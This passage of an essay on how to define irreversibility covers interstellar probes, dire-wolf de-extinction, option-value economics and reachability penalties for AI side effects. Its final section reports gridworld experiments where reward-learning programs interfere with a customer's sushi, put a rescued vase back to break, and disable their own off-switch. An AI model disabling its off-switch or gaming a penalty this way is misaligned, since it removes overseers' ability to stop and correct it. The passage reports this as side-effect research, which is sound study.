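Objects slower than light don't qualify at first, because something faster can still catch them. Suppose a probe leaves Earth at half the speed of light, and an interceptor follows *T* years later at 0.9 of the speed of light. Ignore the time that each needs to accelerate. When the interceptor draws level, *t* years after the probe left, both have covered the same distance:

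0.5*t* = 0.9(*t* − *T*), so *t* = 2.25*T*

In 2.25*T* years the probe covers 1.125*T* light years. An interceptor that leaves two years late catches it 2.25 light years out. If the probe is heading for a star 4.25 light years away, about the distance of the nearest one, the interceptor must leave within 4.25/1.125, or about 3.8, years to catch it before it arrives.

For a target at distance *D*, a probe at speed *u* and an interceptor at speed *v*, with speeds as fractions of the speed of light, the deadline is

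*T\** = *D*(1/*u* − 1/*v*)

The formula is exact, but the deadline depends on the pursuer's speed. For the probe above, it works out as follows.

| Speed of the pursuer (light = 1) | Latest departure after the launch |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None: the launch is irreversible at once |
| 0.6 | 1.4 years |
| 0.9 | 3.8 years |
| 0.99 | 4.2 years |
| 1 (a radio order to turn back) | 4.25 years |

The last row applies only if the probe has a receiver and follows the commands it receives. A guardian could not order anyone to fit a receiver, but it could veto the launch of a probe without one.

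Engines may also improve while the probe is in flight. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) considers a ten-gram probe bound for Alpha Centauri and assumes that achievable speeds keep doubling. On that assumption, the probe arrives earliest if it launches after about 33 years, because a faster probe launched later would overtake one that left sooner. Waiting no longer brings an earlier arrival once probes can travel at 19.6 per cent of the speed of light. A probe at that speed would take nearly 22 years to cover 4.25 light years, and a pursuer travelling close to the speed of light could still catch it by leaving within the first 17. A judge deciding whether real people could catch the probe must therefore forecast nearly two decades of progress in rocketry.

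The strict test avoids the forecast by setting *v* at its limit of 1, so that no invention can ever move the deadline. The price is that it credits humanity with a pursuer that it may never build. For a probe that needs 100,000 years to reach the far side of the galaxy, 50,000 light years away, the strict deadline falls 50,000 years after launch. Until then the far side counts as safe, however many copies the probe has made on the way and however well they defend themselves. (For very distant galaxies, the expansion of the universe brings the deadline forward.)

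The strict test also comes too late for a guardian with only a veto. On launch day the act is still reversible, so the guardian must let it through. It becomes irreversible when the deadline passes, and by then nobody is doing anything the guardian could block. The guardian could instead be allowed to block any act that will become physically impossible to undo unless somebody intervenes first. That rule would cover the probes, but it would also cover an unarmed scientific craft drifting out of the solar system at 17 kilometres a second, which would need about 75,000 years to travel 4.25 light years. To separate the two cases, a judge would have to ask whether anyone is likely to intervene, which depends on people's means and motives as well as on physics.

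### Has anyone undone an extinction?

Since April 2025, Colossal Biosciences, a Texas biotechnology firm, has claimed to have reversed an extinction, the textbook example of an irreversible loss. It advertises that it "successfully restored a once-eradicated species", the dire wolf, which died out in the Americas more than 10,000 years ago.

The method is not in dispute. IBTimes UK's *Dire Wolf Revival Sparks Debate* describes how researchers recovered DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old ear bone, then made 20 edits across 14 genes in grey wolf cells. They moved the nuclei of the edited cells into dogs' eggs, and surrogate dogs carried the embryos. Three animals were born in 2024 and 2025, and Colossal announced two more in December 2026.

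People dispute whether these animals are dire wolves. Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief science officer, called them "grey wolves with 20 edits", according to Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'*, but the company told the same outlet that it had brought back the dire wolf. Shapiro relies on the morphological concept of a species, which classifies animals by their appearance. Critics point to genetic differences instead. Colossal has stated that the grey wolf and dire wolf genomes are 99.5 per cent identical, but one palaeogeneticist estimates that this still leaves more than 12 million differences.

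The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group's *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025), a statement by wolf and dog experts at the International Union for Conservation of Nature, finds no evidence that the animals differ in appearance from grey wolves or resemble dire wolves. The group doesn't accept them even as proxies, or stand-ins, for the lost species. Colossal's reply to the union's guidelines, *IUCN SSC Alignment*, describes the work as a "dire wolf proxy project", a more modest claim than the company makes in its advertising.

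*Reconstructing traits, not restoring lineages* (Davinack and Daniels, 2026) makes the most careful argument against the claim that the edited animals bring back an extinct species. Many biologists treat a species as a population that continues through time, with each generation descending from the last. A genome is at most a partial snapshot of one member. The edited animals descend from grey wolves, whatever genes they carry, so they can't continue a line that ended thousands of years ago. Davinack and Daniels call equating a genome with a lineage "lineage–genome conflation". They accept that someone who defines species by their ecological role could reasonably treat an engineered population as a replacement.

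Their paper separates five things that a person might want back: the lineage, its genetic diversity, its traits, its role in an ecosystem, and the community of species around it. Each calls for different evidence. The wolves at best restore some traits. They restore little diversity, since all five come from two donor lines, and one of them can't reproduce, as UNIAN's *Scientists have created two genetically modified wolves* (2026) reports. Colossal's head of animal care would want 50 genetically diverse founders for a population. The wolves can't restore the old community either, because the mammoths and giant ground sloths that dire wolves hunted are extinct.

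Of the five settings, the dispute is almost entirely about the feature. The parties agree on who did the work and how, and nobody's case rests on the cost. Time matters only for some choices of feature. Colossal expects its first mammoth, made by editing the cells of Asian elephants, in about two years, according to NPR's *Colossal Biosciences breeds controversy while trying to revive mammoths* (2026). Such progress could turn an irreversible loss into a reversible one if the feature is a set of traits, but no progress in gene editing could do so if the feature is the lineage.

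That second result follows from the meaning of "continue", not from physics, because a line of descent that has ended can't continue by definition. It therefore isn't the physical bright line that the guardian wants, although it looks like one. As with the escargot tongs, the loss of anything is irreversible if only the identical thing counts as getting it back.

If the genome is the feature to be restored, physics matters again, because restoration depends on whether the genetic information survives. BioEdge (2026) reports that researchers working from museum pelts could recover only about 95 per cent of the genome of the Christmas Island rat, which died out around 1900. The missing parts affect about 2,500 of its estimated 34,000 genes. If no trace of those parts survives anywhere, no agent can know what to rebuild, though a panel of judges could hardly prove that none does.

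The frog in the fifth test case has better prospects because a museum holds frozen tissue. Davinack and Daniels treat living cells and frozen embryos as a difficult boundary case, since they come from the historical population. Scientists cloned a Pyrenean ibex from preserved cells in 2003, and though the animal didn't survive, ScienceAlert's *Here's Why The Dire Wolf Really Wasn't Brought Back From Extinction* describes it as a stronger claim to de-extinction than the wolves. So the verdict on the frog may depend on whether the museum's cells are still alive. If they are, a guardian would most need to block their disposal.

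A guardian that accepted this would also create a bad incentive. The ecologist Grenyer (2025), in *Why 'de-extinct' dire wolves are a Trojan horse*, worries that people will treat a good genome as a saved game, to replay when conditions improve. To get permission to drain a frog species' last pond, a developer would only have to freeze some of the frogs first. The frozen cells would also stay the same while the insects, diseases and rivals outside the freezer went on evolving. The zoologist who chaired the conservation union's working group on proxies concludes, in comments published by the Science Media Centre, that "for now extinction really is forever". The words "for now" limit this judgement to current techniques, which a strict physical test ignores.

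### The strict test on the eight cases

The verdicts below apply the strict test with no added rule about future deadlines.

| Test case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interstellar probes | Reversible at launch, irreversible after the deadline | A fast enough pursuer can catch them until then |
| Radio message | Irreversible at once | Nothing can overtake it |
| Handing control to an AI | Reversible | No law of physics stops the AI from giving control back |
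| Weapon design | Reversible | People could in principle delete every copy and forget the contents |
| Species dying out | Depends on the feature | A lineage can't resume, but traits might return |
| Highway through a forest | Reversible | New trees can reach the same age |
| Unamendable clause | Reversible | A later parliament can ignore it |
| Altered motivation | Reversible | The same technique restores the old motives |

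The test does well on two of the four requirements for a definition. Different judges would reach the same verdict on a message or a probe, because they need only distances and speeds, and their ethical views don't affect the calculation. It fails badly on coverage. Of Ord's two examples, the guardian could not veto the handover to a superintelligence at all, and could not veto the settlement of the galaxy on the day when stopping it would be easiest.

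The veto could also reach ordinary activities, since television masts, airport radars and bedroom lamps all send light or radio waves irretrievably into space. To exempt these sources, the mandate would have to protect something narrower, such as other civilisations' ignorance of humanity, and specify how strong a signal must be to count.

The line between a message and a probe is also blurry in practice. For a probe sent to the nearest star, the strict deadline for launching an interceptor is 4.25 years if the probe travels at half the speed of light, about six months at 0.9 and about 16 days at 0.99. The deadline shrinks smoothly towards zero as the probe's speed approaches that of light. Zero is a natural break in principle, but nobody could build and launch an interceptor in 16 days, so a sensible guardian would treat the fastest probe like the message. It would then have to choose how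 many days or years are too few, and that threshold would be a convention.

A defender could keep the strict test as a minimum, a short list of acts that the guardian may block without argument, and add a second test for everything else. This is reasonable, since hardly anyone would deny that a sent message cannot be called back. But the second test would then apply to the AI handover, the weapon design and the altered motives, so in practice it would set the limit on the guardian's power. In those cases people lose the ability to choose differently later, even though the laws of nature would still allow a reversal. Economists have a method for valuing that loss.

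## Option-value definitions: the price of closing a choice

An option is a right to do something later without a duty to do it. In one of Sunstein's examples, an investor buys land with gold deposits that nobody can yet mine at a profit, so that she can start digging if the cost of extraction falls. She pays for a choice she may never use. An act that closes a choice destroys an option like this, and economists measure the loss as the amount people should pay to keep the choice open.

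### The redwood forest

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, imagined an authority that must either keep a virgin redwood forest for wilderness recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, and that cannot yet estimate the costs and benefits. If it waits, it can still log once it learns that the timber is worth more, but it cannot correct the mistake of logging a forest that turns out to have been worth more standing. Arrow and Fisher concluded that planners should adjust the expected benefits of an irreversible decision "to reflect the loss of options it entails". This applies even to a planner who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average result.

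Fisher later gave three conditions under which a reversible alternative has this extra value. People must be uncertain about future costs and benefits, the uncertainty must be likely to shrink with time, and at least one alternative must be irreversible. A couple considering marriage in a country where divorce is difficult faces all three conditions, and Sunstein expects them to do far more to keep their options open than if divorce were easy.

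Under the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, uncertainty and irreversibility change the usual decision rule only if there is an opportunity to learn. This is the condition in dispute for the long reflection. Defenders expect people's moral judgement to improve with time, and critics doubt it.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose an act gains 100 with probability *p* and otherwise loses 60. Waiting would reveal which, at a cost *c* that covers both the inquiry and the delay. The two courses are worth:

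Acting now: 100*p* − 60(1 − *p*)

Waiting: 100*p* − *c*

People who wait go ahead only if the news is good, so they never suffer the loss of 60. Waiting is therefore better whenever *c* is below 60(1 − *p*).

| Probability of the gain | Acting now | Waiting, before its cost | Most that waiting may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 84 | 90 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 98.4 | 99 | 0.6 |

If somebody can undo the loss for *k*, which is less than 60, anyone who acts and gets the bad result will pay *k* instead of bearing the loss. The most that waiting can cost and still be worthwhile therefore falls to *k*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.9, this limit is 0 if undoing the act is free, 2 if it costs 20, 5.9 if it costs 59, and 6 if nobody can undo it. The limit rises by only 0.1 between the last two cases, although the difference between "very expensive to undo" and "impossible to undo" seems important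 in ordinary speech.

Defining irreversibility by option value makes it one continuous number that also includes the chance of regret. An act with a 50% chance of a mistake that people could undo at a cost of 12 scores 6, and so does an act with a 10% chance of a permanent loss of 60. A guardian that relied on this number would treat a likely mistake that is inexpensive to fix the same as an unlikely, permanent one.

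The quality of the learning matters just as much. Suppose waiting reveals the truth with probability *r* and otherwise reveals nothing. At *p* = 0.9, people who learn nothing will go ahead anyway, so waiting is worthwhile only if the loss from delay is at most *r* × 60(1 − *p*). If *r* is 0.1, that limit is 0.6, compared with 6 if waiting is certain to reveal the truth. In these terms, to doubt that reflection leads to better answers is to claim that *r* is close to zero. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, relate the value of flexibility more generally to how much information a person expects to receive.

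### Two option values, two mandates

Economists use "option value" for two different quantities. One is Arrow and Fisher's, now called quasi-option value. The other comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment under uncertainty. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) examines how the two are related, and Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) explains where they differ.

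Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that people wait. It is how much better a planner does by waiting and using the new information than by waiting and ignoring it. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net gain from being able to wait. It is how much better people can do when they may act now or later than when they must act now or never.

In the example, acting now has a positive expected value whenever *p* is above 0.375. Above that point, the quasi-option value is 60(1 − *p*), regardless of the cost of waiting, *c*. Dixit and Pindyck's value is 60(1 − *p*) − *c*, or zero if that is negative. At *p* = 0.9, raising *c* from 2 to 8 reduces Dixit and Pindyck's value from 4 to zero, while the quasi-option value stays at 6.

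Traeger shows that a planner can't decide by comparing the quasi-option value alone with the expected gain from acting now, because a postponed act can still go ahead. At *c* = 2, postponing the act without any learning is worth 84 − 2 = 82. Adding the quasi-option value of 6 makes waiting worth 88, which is more than the 84 from acting now. Comparing only 6 with 84 would lead the planner to act at once.

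Each quantity would give the guardian a different mandate. Under Dixit and Pindyck's, the guardian blocks an act whenever the value of waiting is above zero. That threshold is principled, since zero is where waiting stops being better than acting. But the rule applies to every decision anyone makes. A family that would do slightly better to wait a month before selling its house would need the guardian's permission to sell today. The guardian would be supervising the timing of everyone's choices, and the word "irreversible" would no longer limit it.

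The alternative is to block acts whose quasi-option value exceeds some fixed amount. That would exempt the family, but the threshold would be set by convention. The guardian would block the example act at a threshold of 5 but not at 7. The rule also leaves out *c*, the loss from delay. With a threshold of 5 and *c* = 8, the guardian would block an act worth 84 to obtain a delayed one worth 82. Applicants could also respond by proposing something smaller. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the results about option value change when people can develop part of a site rather than only all or none of it.

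### Whose probabilities, whose values

To compute either quantity, the guardian needs figures for *p*, the gain, the loss and the cost of waiting. Businesses get these from markets and forecasts. A guardian of the long reflection would have to take most of them from ethics.

Even if they agreed on every empirical fact, a totalist judge would count a region of space settled by a trillion minds as the gain, while a critical-level judge would count it as the loss. The natural fix is to let *p* be the probability that the totalist is right, but then the guardian must again weigh moral views against each other.

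The guardian also cannot take the probability from the people it restrains, because option value is small when people are sure of themselves, even if they are wrong. If Aristotle had put the chance that slavery was just at 0.99, an option-value test using his figure would have given almost no reason to wait. The same is true for citizens who hand power to an AI whose goals they think excellent. The guardian could correct for overconfidence. If people who felt 99 per cent sure of a moral claim had turned out right seven times in ten, then *p* would be 0.7 and the quasi-option value would be 18, rather than the 0.6 that their own confidence implies. But someone would have to use today's morality to decide which past moral claims were right.

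The loss from delay also depends on how far to discount the welfare of people who live later, a long-disputed moral question. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal chances, and waiting one period reveals which. Waiting is better than investing now only if people value a result one period later at more than two-thirds of the same result now. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the value of a later result falls below two-thirds after 41 years, so waiting a century to learn the project's return would be worse than investing now. At a rate of zero, a later result keeps its full value, so even a wait of 10,000 years would be better than investing now.

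Aldred (2012), in *Climate change uncertainty, irreversibility and the precautionary principle*, rejects the option-value argument more thoroughly because he thinks it misrepresents both uncertainty and irreversibility. He develops an alternative from Keynesian uncertainty, in which people have no sound basis for a numerical probability, and he interprets irreversibility as incommensurability, the lack of a common measure with other goods. The example illustrates his criticism about uncertainty. If a judge can say only that *p* lies between 0.5 and 0.99, the quasi-option value lies between 0.6 and 30, so the judge can't tell whether it exceeds 5. Aldred also explores the limits of economists' formal theories for such cases, so his alternative doesn't provide a ready-made calculation either.

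Rough numbers may still be enough for the largest acts. If the possible loss is one trillion, the quasi-option value is 100 billion at *p* = 0.9 and 100 million at *p* = 0.9999. Two judges whose estimates of the chance of regret differ by a factor of a thousand would therefore both place the act far above any threshold that a highway could reach. This natural break between the largest acts and ordinary ones is the best argument for an option-value mandate, but it exists only for judges who count the welfare of vast future populations. A judge who counts only people alive today would see little at stake in the probes and might rank them below the highway.

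### Losing something unique

Sunstein thinks option value leaves out part of what people mean when they call a loss irreversible. People who grieve for an extinct species of tiger mean that nothing else is the same kind of good, not only that compensation would be expensive. In this second conception, which he takes from environmental ethics, a loss is irreversible when it removes something qualitatively distinctive that has no real substitute. He thinks option value fits climate change best, while the second conception fits the extinction of species.

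Uniqueness can't restore a sharp line without a judgement of worth, even if a thing either has a substitute or doesn't. No other drawing replaces a child's drawing for her parents, so a guardian that protected everything unique could stop them from throwing it away. To let the drawing go and keep the frog, someone has to decide that the frog matters more. Sunstein asks for particular attention to goods that are "cherished and qualitatively distinctive", and "cherished" is a judgement of worth.

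Even if judges agreed on a list of unique goods, they couldn't decide cases from the list alone. Sunstein stresses that unique does not mean infinitely valuable, since people will pay only so much to protect an endangered species. A guardian that finds a loss incommensurable must still decide whether the reason for accepting it is good enough. Sunstein concedes that this conception is hard to apply, and he recommends no particular rule. The conception also misses some of the acts that most worry defenders of the long reflection, because the probes might fill a lifeless galaxy without destroying anything that anybody cherishes.

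American courts have tried a rule of this kind. A preliminary injunction, a court order that stops a project while a case is pending, works much like a guardian's veto. Sunstein recounts that for years some federal appeals courts presumed environmental damage to be irreparable, a category close to his own, which made an injunction likely whenever an agency had failed to study a project's effects properly. In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected the presumption. It accepted that such damage is often permanent and that money can seldom make up for it, but it required judges to balance the harms in each case. Judges could do so within a body of law that already ranked many of the interests involved, but a guardian of the long reflection would have no such law.

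Unlike the long reflection, these injunctions also allowed time to complete a specific document, an environmental impact statement, and judges could tell when it was finished.

### Ranking choices without pricing them

If valuing the options is what brings ethics in, perhaps the guardian could look only at which options remain. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how people rank sets of options, such as menus, from which they will later choose one thing. A diner who already knows what she will want should value a menu at the value of its best dish, so adding a second-best dish is worth nothing to her. Kreps considered people for whom a menu is at least as good as any shorter menu contained in it and may be strictly better than each of its parts. His theorem represents them as if they were unsure of their own future tastes:

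value of a menu = Σ *π*(*s*) × (value under taste *s* of the best dish on the menu)

*π*(*s*) is the weight on taste *s*, and the sum runs over all the tastes the diner might turn out to have. Suppose she is equally likely to want fish or meat. The dish she wants is worth 10 and the other is worth 4, so a menu with one dish is worth 7 and a menu with both is worth 10. If moral conclusions replace tastes, this is a fair model of a humanity that doesn't yet know what it will decide.

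If every future still possible after an act is also possible after waiting, then waiting leaves at least as good a set of options whatever one's preferences, and judges with opposite moral views would have to agree on that. The difficulty is how to describe the futures. If the descriptions omit dates, waiting keeps every future possible, because people can build the highway later. But they can also boil the kettle later, so the guardian could block both. If the descriptions include dates, waiting rules out "a highway open by next summer" and building rules out "an old forest next summer". Neither set of futures contains the other, so the comparison never classifies an act as irreversible. So depending on the description, the definition again makes either every act irreversible or none.

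A guardian needs a way to compare menus when neither contains the other. One way is to count the states that remain reachable, and another is to look for acts that do well under many value systems. Nehring (1999) studies choices that lead to uncertain menus, made by people who expect contingencies they can't foresee, and characterises a preference for "more opportunities in expectation". For any list of things people could come to want, a guardian might estimate the chance that at least one will still be available. If waiting gives at least as high a chance as acting for every list, it is the more robust choice.

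One choice will seldom give the better chance for every option, as the handover to an AI shows. Waiting gives a better chance of having a government that citizens can dismiss, but handing over control might give a better chance of a cure that arrives in time for people now ill. To prefer waiting, the guardian must give the first option more weight than the second, which again requires it to value the options.

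Inferring the weights from behaviour doesn't solve this problem. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that existing models built on Kreps's idea can't separate tastes from beliefs. A moral conclusion with a probability of 0.2 and stakes of 50 contributes 10 to the value of a menu, and so does one with a probability of 0.5 and stakes of 20. A guardian that watched which menus people preferred couldn't tell whether they thought a conclusion unlikely or unimportant. Sadowski's remedy is to observe how people's choices change with outside information. This would help with probabilities about facts, but it is less clear what the equivalent evidence would be for a moral conclusion nobody has reached yet.

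A larger menu isn't always better, either. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's analysis to people who sometimes prefer commitment, such as a dieter who would prefer a menu without cake. Sunstein makes the same point about societies, which may make sacrifices to give up flexibility. His examples include Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, and constitutions, through which people bind themselves to firm rules. A guardian that treated every lost option as a harm would be taking a side against people who see some commitments as achievements. The long reflection is itself a commitment, since it binds people who would otherwise launch the probes.

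### What the eight cases score

The verdicts below assume that the guardian blocks acts whose quasi-option value exceeds a fixed threshold.

| Test case | Quasi-option value | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Interstellar probes | Enormous, if distant populations count | Whether a settled galaxy would be good, bad or unimportant |
| Radio message | Anywhere from negligible to very large | The chance of a dangerous listener, and whether more astronomy would reveal one |
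| Handing control to an AI | Very large, unless judges accept the citizens' own confidence | Whose probability counts |
| Weapon design | Large | How much people would learn about its dangers before publication |
| Species dying out | Small if the frog is one amenity among many, large if it is irreplaceable | The worth of the lineage |
| Highway through a forest | Moderate | The worth of very old trees |
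| Unamendable clause | Small if later parliaments would ignore it, large if they would obey | The political cost of undoing it |
| Altered motivation | Close to zero | Whether anyone would choose to undo it |

This definition covers far more of what matters than the strict physical test. Most judges would score both of Ord's examples highly on the day of the decision, not only after some deadline has passed. Ordinary purchases and games of tennis score so low that any sensible threshold exempts them. The definition is weak on agreement between judges and on neutrality, because nearly every entry in the last column is partly or wholly a moral question.

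Quasi-option value understates the reason to wait in the case of the weapon design because it includes only the gain from learning. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on the EA Forum, notes that delay can be better either because people may make a better-informed decision later or because the act itself may become more beneficial. If laboratories developed a defence during the delay, publication would do less harm even if nobody had learned anything new about the weapon.

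Altered motivation scores badly wrong. The technique that removes people's concern for status could also restore it, so the undo cost might be 2 against a loss of 60. At *p* = 0.9 the quasi-option value is then 0.2, and the guardian lets the programme go ahead. But that calculation assumes that people who suffer the loss will notice it and pay to reverse it. If the chance that they do is *m*, the expected loss after a bad result is

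2*m* + 60(1 − *m*)

When *m* is 1, the quasi-option value is 2. But after the programme nobody wants the old motives back, so *m* is close to zero, the expected loss is close to 60 and the quasi-option value is close to 6. The 60 counts as a loss only by the standards people held before the programme. By their new standards they have lost nothing, and a guardian that uses the old standards gives priority to the values people happen to hold now.

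The same correction applies to the highway, where a later government may have the money to replant but not want to. In both cases the guardian needs to know what people will want, which is hard to predict and harder to judge. It also needs to know whether any available course of action leads from the new state back to the old one, which it can work out without a theory of value.

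## Reachability definitions: whether there is a way back

Under a reachability definition, an act is irreversible if no course of action leads from the state after it back to the state before it. A judge can apply this test without deciding whether the new state is desirable. Computer scientists have a standard way of mapping states and the actions that connect them, and it comes closer to a bright line than the definitions based on physics or on option value.

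### The best chance of getting back

The map consists of states, actions and policies. A *state* describes the world at one moment, in as much detail as the mapmaker chooses. An *action* takes the world from one state to another, and chance may affect which one. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state, so it also covers what to do after bad luck. If the next state depends only on the present state and the action, mathematicians call the map a Markov decision process.

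The reachability of *y* from *x* is the highest probability, over all policies, of ever getting from *x* to *y*:

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max over all policies of P(the world ever reaches *y*, starting from *x*)

If an act takes the world from *x* to *y*, the guardian needs *R*(*y*; *x*), the best chance of getting back to *x*. Of the five settings, the feature is the whole state, the horizon and the budget are unlimited, and the party is whoever carries out the policy. This map contains only the actions that a particular party can take, whereas the strict physical test allowed any agent that the laws of nature permit.

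If every action has only one possible outcome, each policy traces a single path from *y*, which either passes through *x* or never does. The best chance of return is therefore exactly 1 or 0, so nobody has to choose a threshold. Two judges with the same map will also agree on which moves have a way back, whatever they think of the destinations, because the answer depends only on the map.

### A treaty and a launch

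In a simple example, the state of the world depends only on whether a space treaty is in force and whether the probes have left. Governments can join or leave the treaty at any time. They can send the probes at any time but can never recall them.

| State | Treaty | Probes | States still reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Off | Not sent | A, B, C, D |
| B | On | Not sent | A, B, C, D |
| C | Off | Sent | C, D |
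| D | On | Sent | C, D |

Signing the treaty takes the world from A to B, and every state is still reachable from B. Sending the probes takes it from A to C, from which nobody can get back to A or B. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, introduced a score for this kind of loss:

relative reachability loss = (1/*n*) × Σ max(*R*(*b*; *s*) − *R*(*y*; *s*), 0)

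The sum runs over all *n* states *s*, *y* is the state after the act, and *b* is the baseline, here the state the world would stay in if nobody acted. Signing loses nothing and scores 0. Sending the probes loses A and B, so it scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. A guardian that may block any act with a loss above zero would stop the launch and allow the signing, as defenders of the long reflection would want.

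Now suppose an archivist adds one more fact to each state: whether a treaty has ever existed. This changes the description of the states but nobody's powers. The treaty can be in three conditions (never signed, in force or lapsed), which makes six states once the probes are included. Governments can still leave the treaty at any time, but no action leads back to "never signed". The first signature therefore makes two of the six states unreachable, which gives it a score of 0.33, and the guardian may block it.

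Launching the probes can even get the same score as signing the treaty. Once the treaty is in force, four of the six states are reachable, and the launch cuts that to two, which is also a loss of two out of six.

Adding a detail to the description of a state can make a reversible move irreversible, but not the other way around, because anyone who returns to the earlier state under the fuller description has also returned to it under the shorter one. Adding details can therefore only add to the moves the guardian may block. If the description includes the date, the argument from time applies again, because no one can return to an earlier date.

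### Sushi, a vase and a box

Krakovna and colleagues, researchers at the AI company DeepMind, designed their score for software. They wanted a program that learns from rewards to avoid needless damage on the way to its goal, such as breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. Their method subtracts a penalty after each action:

reward − β × (distance of the present state from a baseline)

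The number β sets how much weight damage gets relative to the task. The designer must also choose a baseline and a way to measure distance from it. The researchers tested these choices in gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms where the program moves one square at a time.

The simplest baseline is the program's starting state. In the Sushi gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so it counts as a departure from the starting state. Programs with this baseline and a relative reachability penalty took the dish off the belt, even though this didn't help them reach their goal. The researchers call this interference.

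A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the program had never acted. This baseline gives the program no reason to stop the meal, but it fails in the Vase gridworld, where a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The program earns 50 points for lifting the vase off. Without the program the vase would have broken, so keeping it intact counts as a lasting departure from the baseline. Programs with this baseline lifted the vase off, collected the reward and then put it back on the belt to break, a behavior called offsetting.

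*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduces the third baseline, stepwise inaction. It compares each action with doing nothing at that one step, so it penalizes the program once for each action and never for doing nothing. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the program puts it on the belt, it compares the futures that would follow each choice if the program did nothing more.

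The third gridworld, Box, tests the measure of distance. A box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where the program can still move it. Even on the longer route, the program can't get back to the exact starting state, because after pushing the box back it would be standing on the wrong side of it. Plain unreachability, 1 − *R*, is therefore at its maximum of 1 on both routes and gives the program no reason to take the longer one. By the same measure, breaking a hundred vases is no worse than breaking one. Relative reachability penalizes the corner route more, because a box in the corner puts more states out of reach.

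Turner and colleagues proposed another measure, attainable utility, which uses goals in place of states. For each goal *g* in a set of *m* goals, let *V*(*g*, *s*) be the best result that the program could achieve from state *s*. The distance is then

(1/*m*) × Σ |*V*(*g*, *b*) − *V*(*g*, *y*)|

Relative reachability is close to a special case of attainable utility with one goal for each state, except that it counts only losses, while attainable utility also counts gains.

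Krakovna and colleagues compared all the combinations, averaging over 20 runs of each.

| Gridworld | Unwanted behaviour | Choices that produced it | Choices that avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the customer's dish | Starting-state baseline with relative reachability or attainable utility | Either inaction baseline |
| Vase | Puts the rescued vase back on the belt | Inaction baseline with most measures | Stepwise inaction or starting-state baseline |
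| Box | Pushes the box into the corner | Plain unreachability with any baseline | Relative reachability or attainable utility |

Relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline performed well in all three toy rooms. The only other choice that did so was relative reachability with the ordinary inaction baseline and no discount for the time it takes to get back. The researchers say that they can't compute the exact score for anything more complex than these rooms. They also chose β by trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the one that produced the best behaviour by the designer's true preferences. They had written those preferences down in advance, but a guardian of the long reflection would have no such record to check against.

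The Box result matters for a guardian because any yes-or-no definition of irreversibility, like plain unreachability, puts a chipped cup and a ruined continent in the same class. To separate them, the guardian needs a graded measure of how large each irreversible change is.

### Later changes to the score

In a second set of gridworlds, Turner and colleagues gave a program the chance to disable its own off-switch. A program with a relative reachability penalty did so, because staying on makes no states unreachable. An attainable utility penalty prevented this by counting gains as well as losses. A guardian that counted only losses would similarly allow people to build the probes without launching them, since the probes could still be taken apart. Any rogue engineer could then launch them, which could not be undone. Counting gains would solve this problem, but it would also penalize every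 useful invention, and Krakovna and colleagues warn that this kind of penalty can impede desirable change.

In the same experiments, Turner and colleagues used random goals, and as few as five were enough to make the program careful. Keeping the ability to pursue random goals tended to keep the ability to pursue the right one, even when the right one wasn't on the list. This is the most encouraging finding for the long reflection, because people who don't yet know what they value are in a similar position. They could try to keep many arbitrary aims achievable without ranking them, though the result would still depend on which states the map contains, since the goals are defined over those states.

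Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) gave the score a firmer justification in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They argue that damage matters because someone may later want to do something else in the same place, such as put flowers in a vase that is now broken. Their program earns a bonus for still being able to complete a randomly chosen future task. They prove that, when outcomes are certain, a suitable baseline removes any reason to interfere with events like the sushi customer's meal.

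They also found a flaw in stepwise inaction. Suppose a program opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will blow in and knock over a vase. The program is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the program gets no further penalty for walking away. The 2020 paper therefore recommends comparing with a world in which the program did nothing from the beginning, the baseline that led programs to put the rescued vase back on the belt. It leaves open what "doing nothing" should mean when that isn't obvious.

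Researchers haven't settled the matter since. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline because that baseline penalizes each action only once. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the idea of attainable utility but accepts any scoring function in place of goals. It also adjusts the strength of the penalty during operation to guarantee that the rate of violations stays within a limit, which somebody still has to choose.

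A guardian with only a veto faces a harder version of the door problem. Say a ministry wants to dig a canal between two lakes, with a gate to keep a predatory fish out of the second. If the ministry digs the canal and leaves the gate open, the guardian can't order it closed. The guardian can only refuse the canal at the start, and to do that fairly it must predict what the ministry will do with the gate.

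The guardian must also define "nobody acts." Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a driver on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. If that crash is the baseline, spilling coffee over the seats counts as no harm.

### Recipes for undoing

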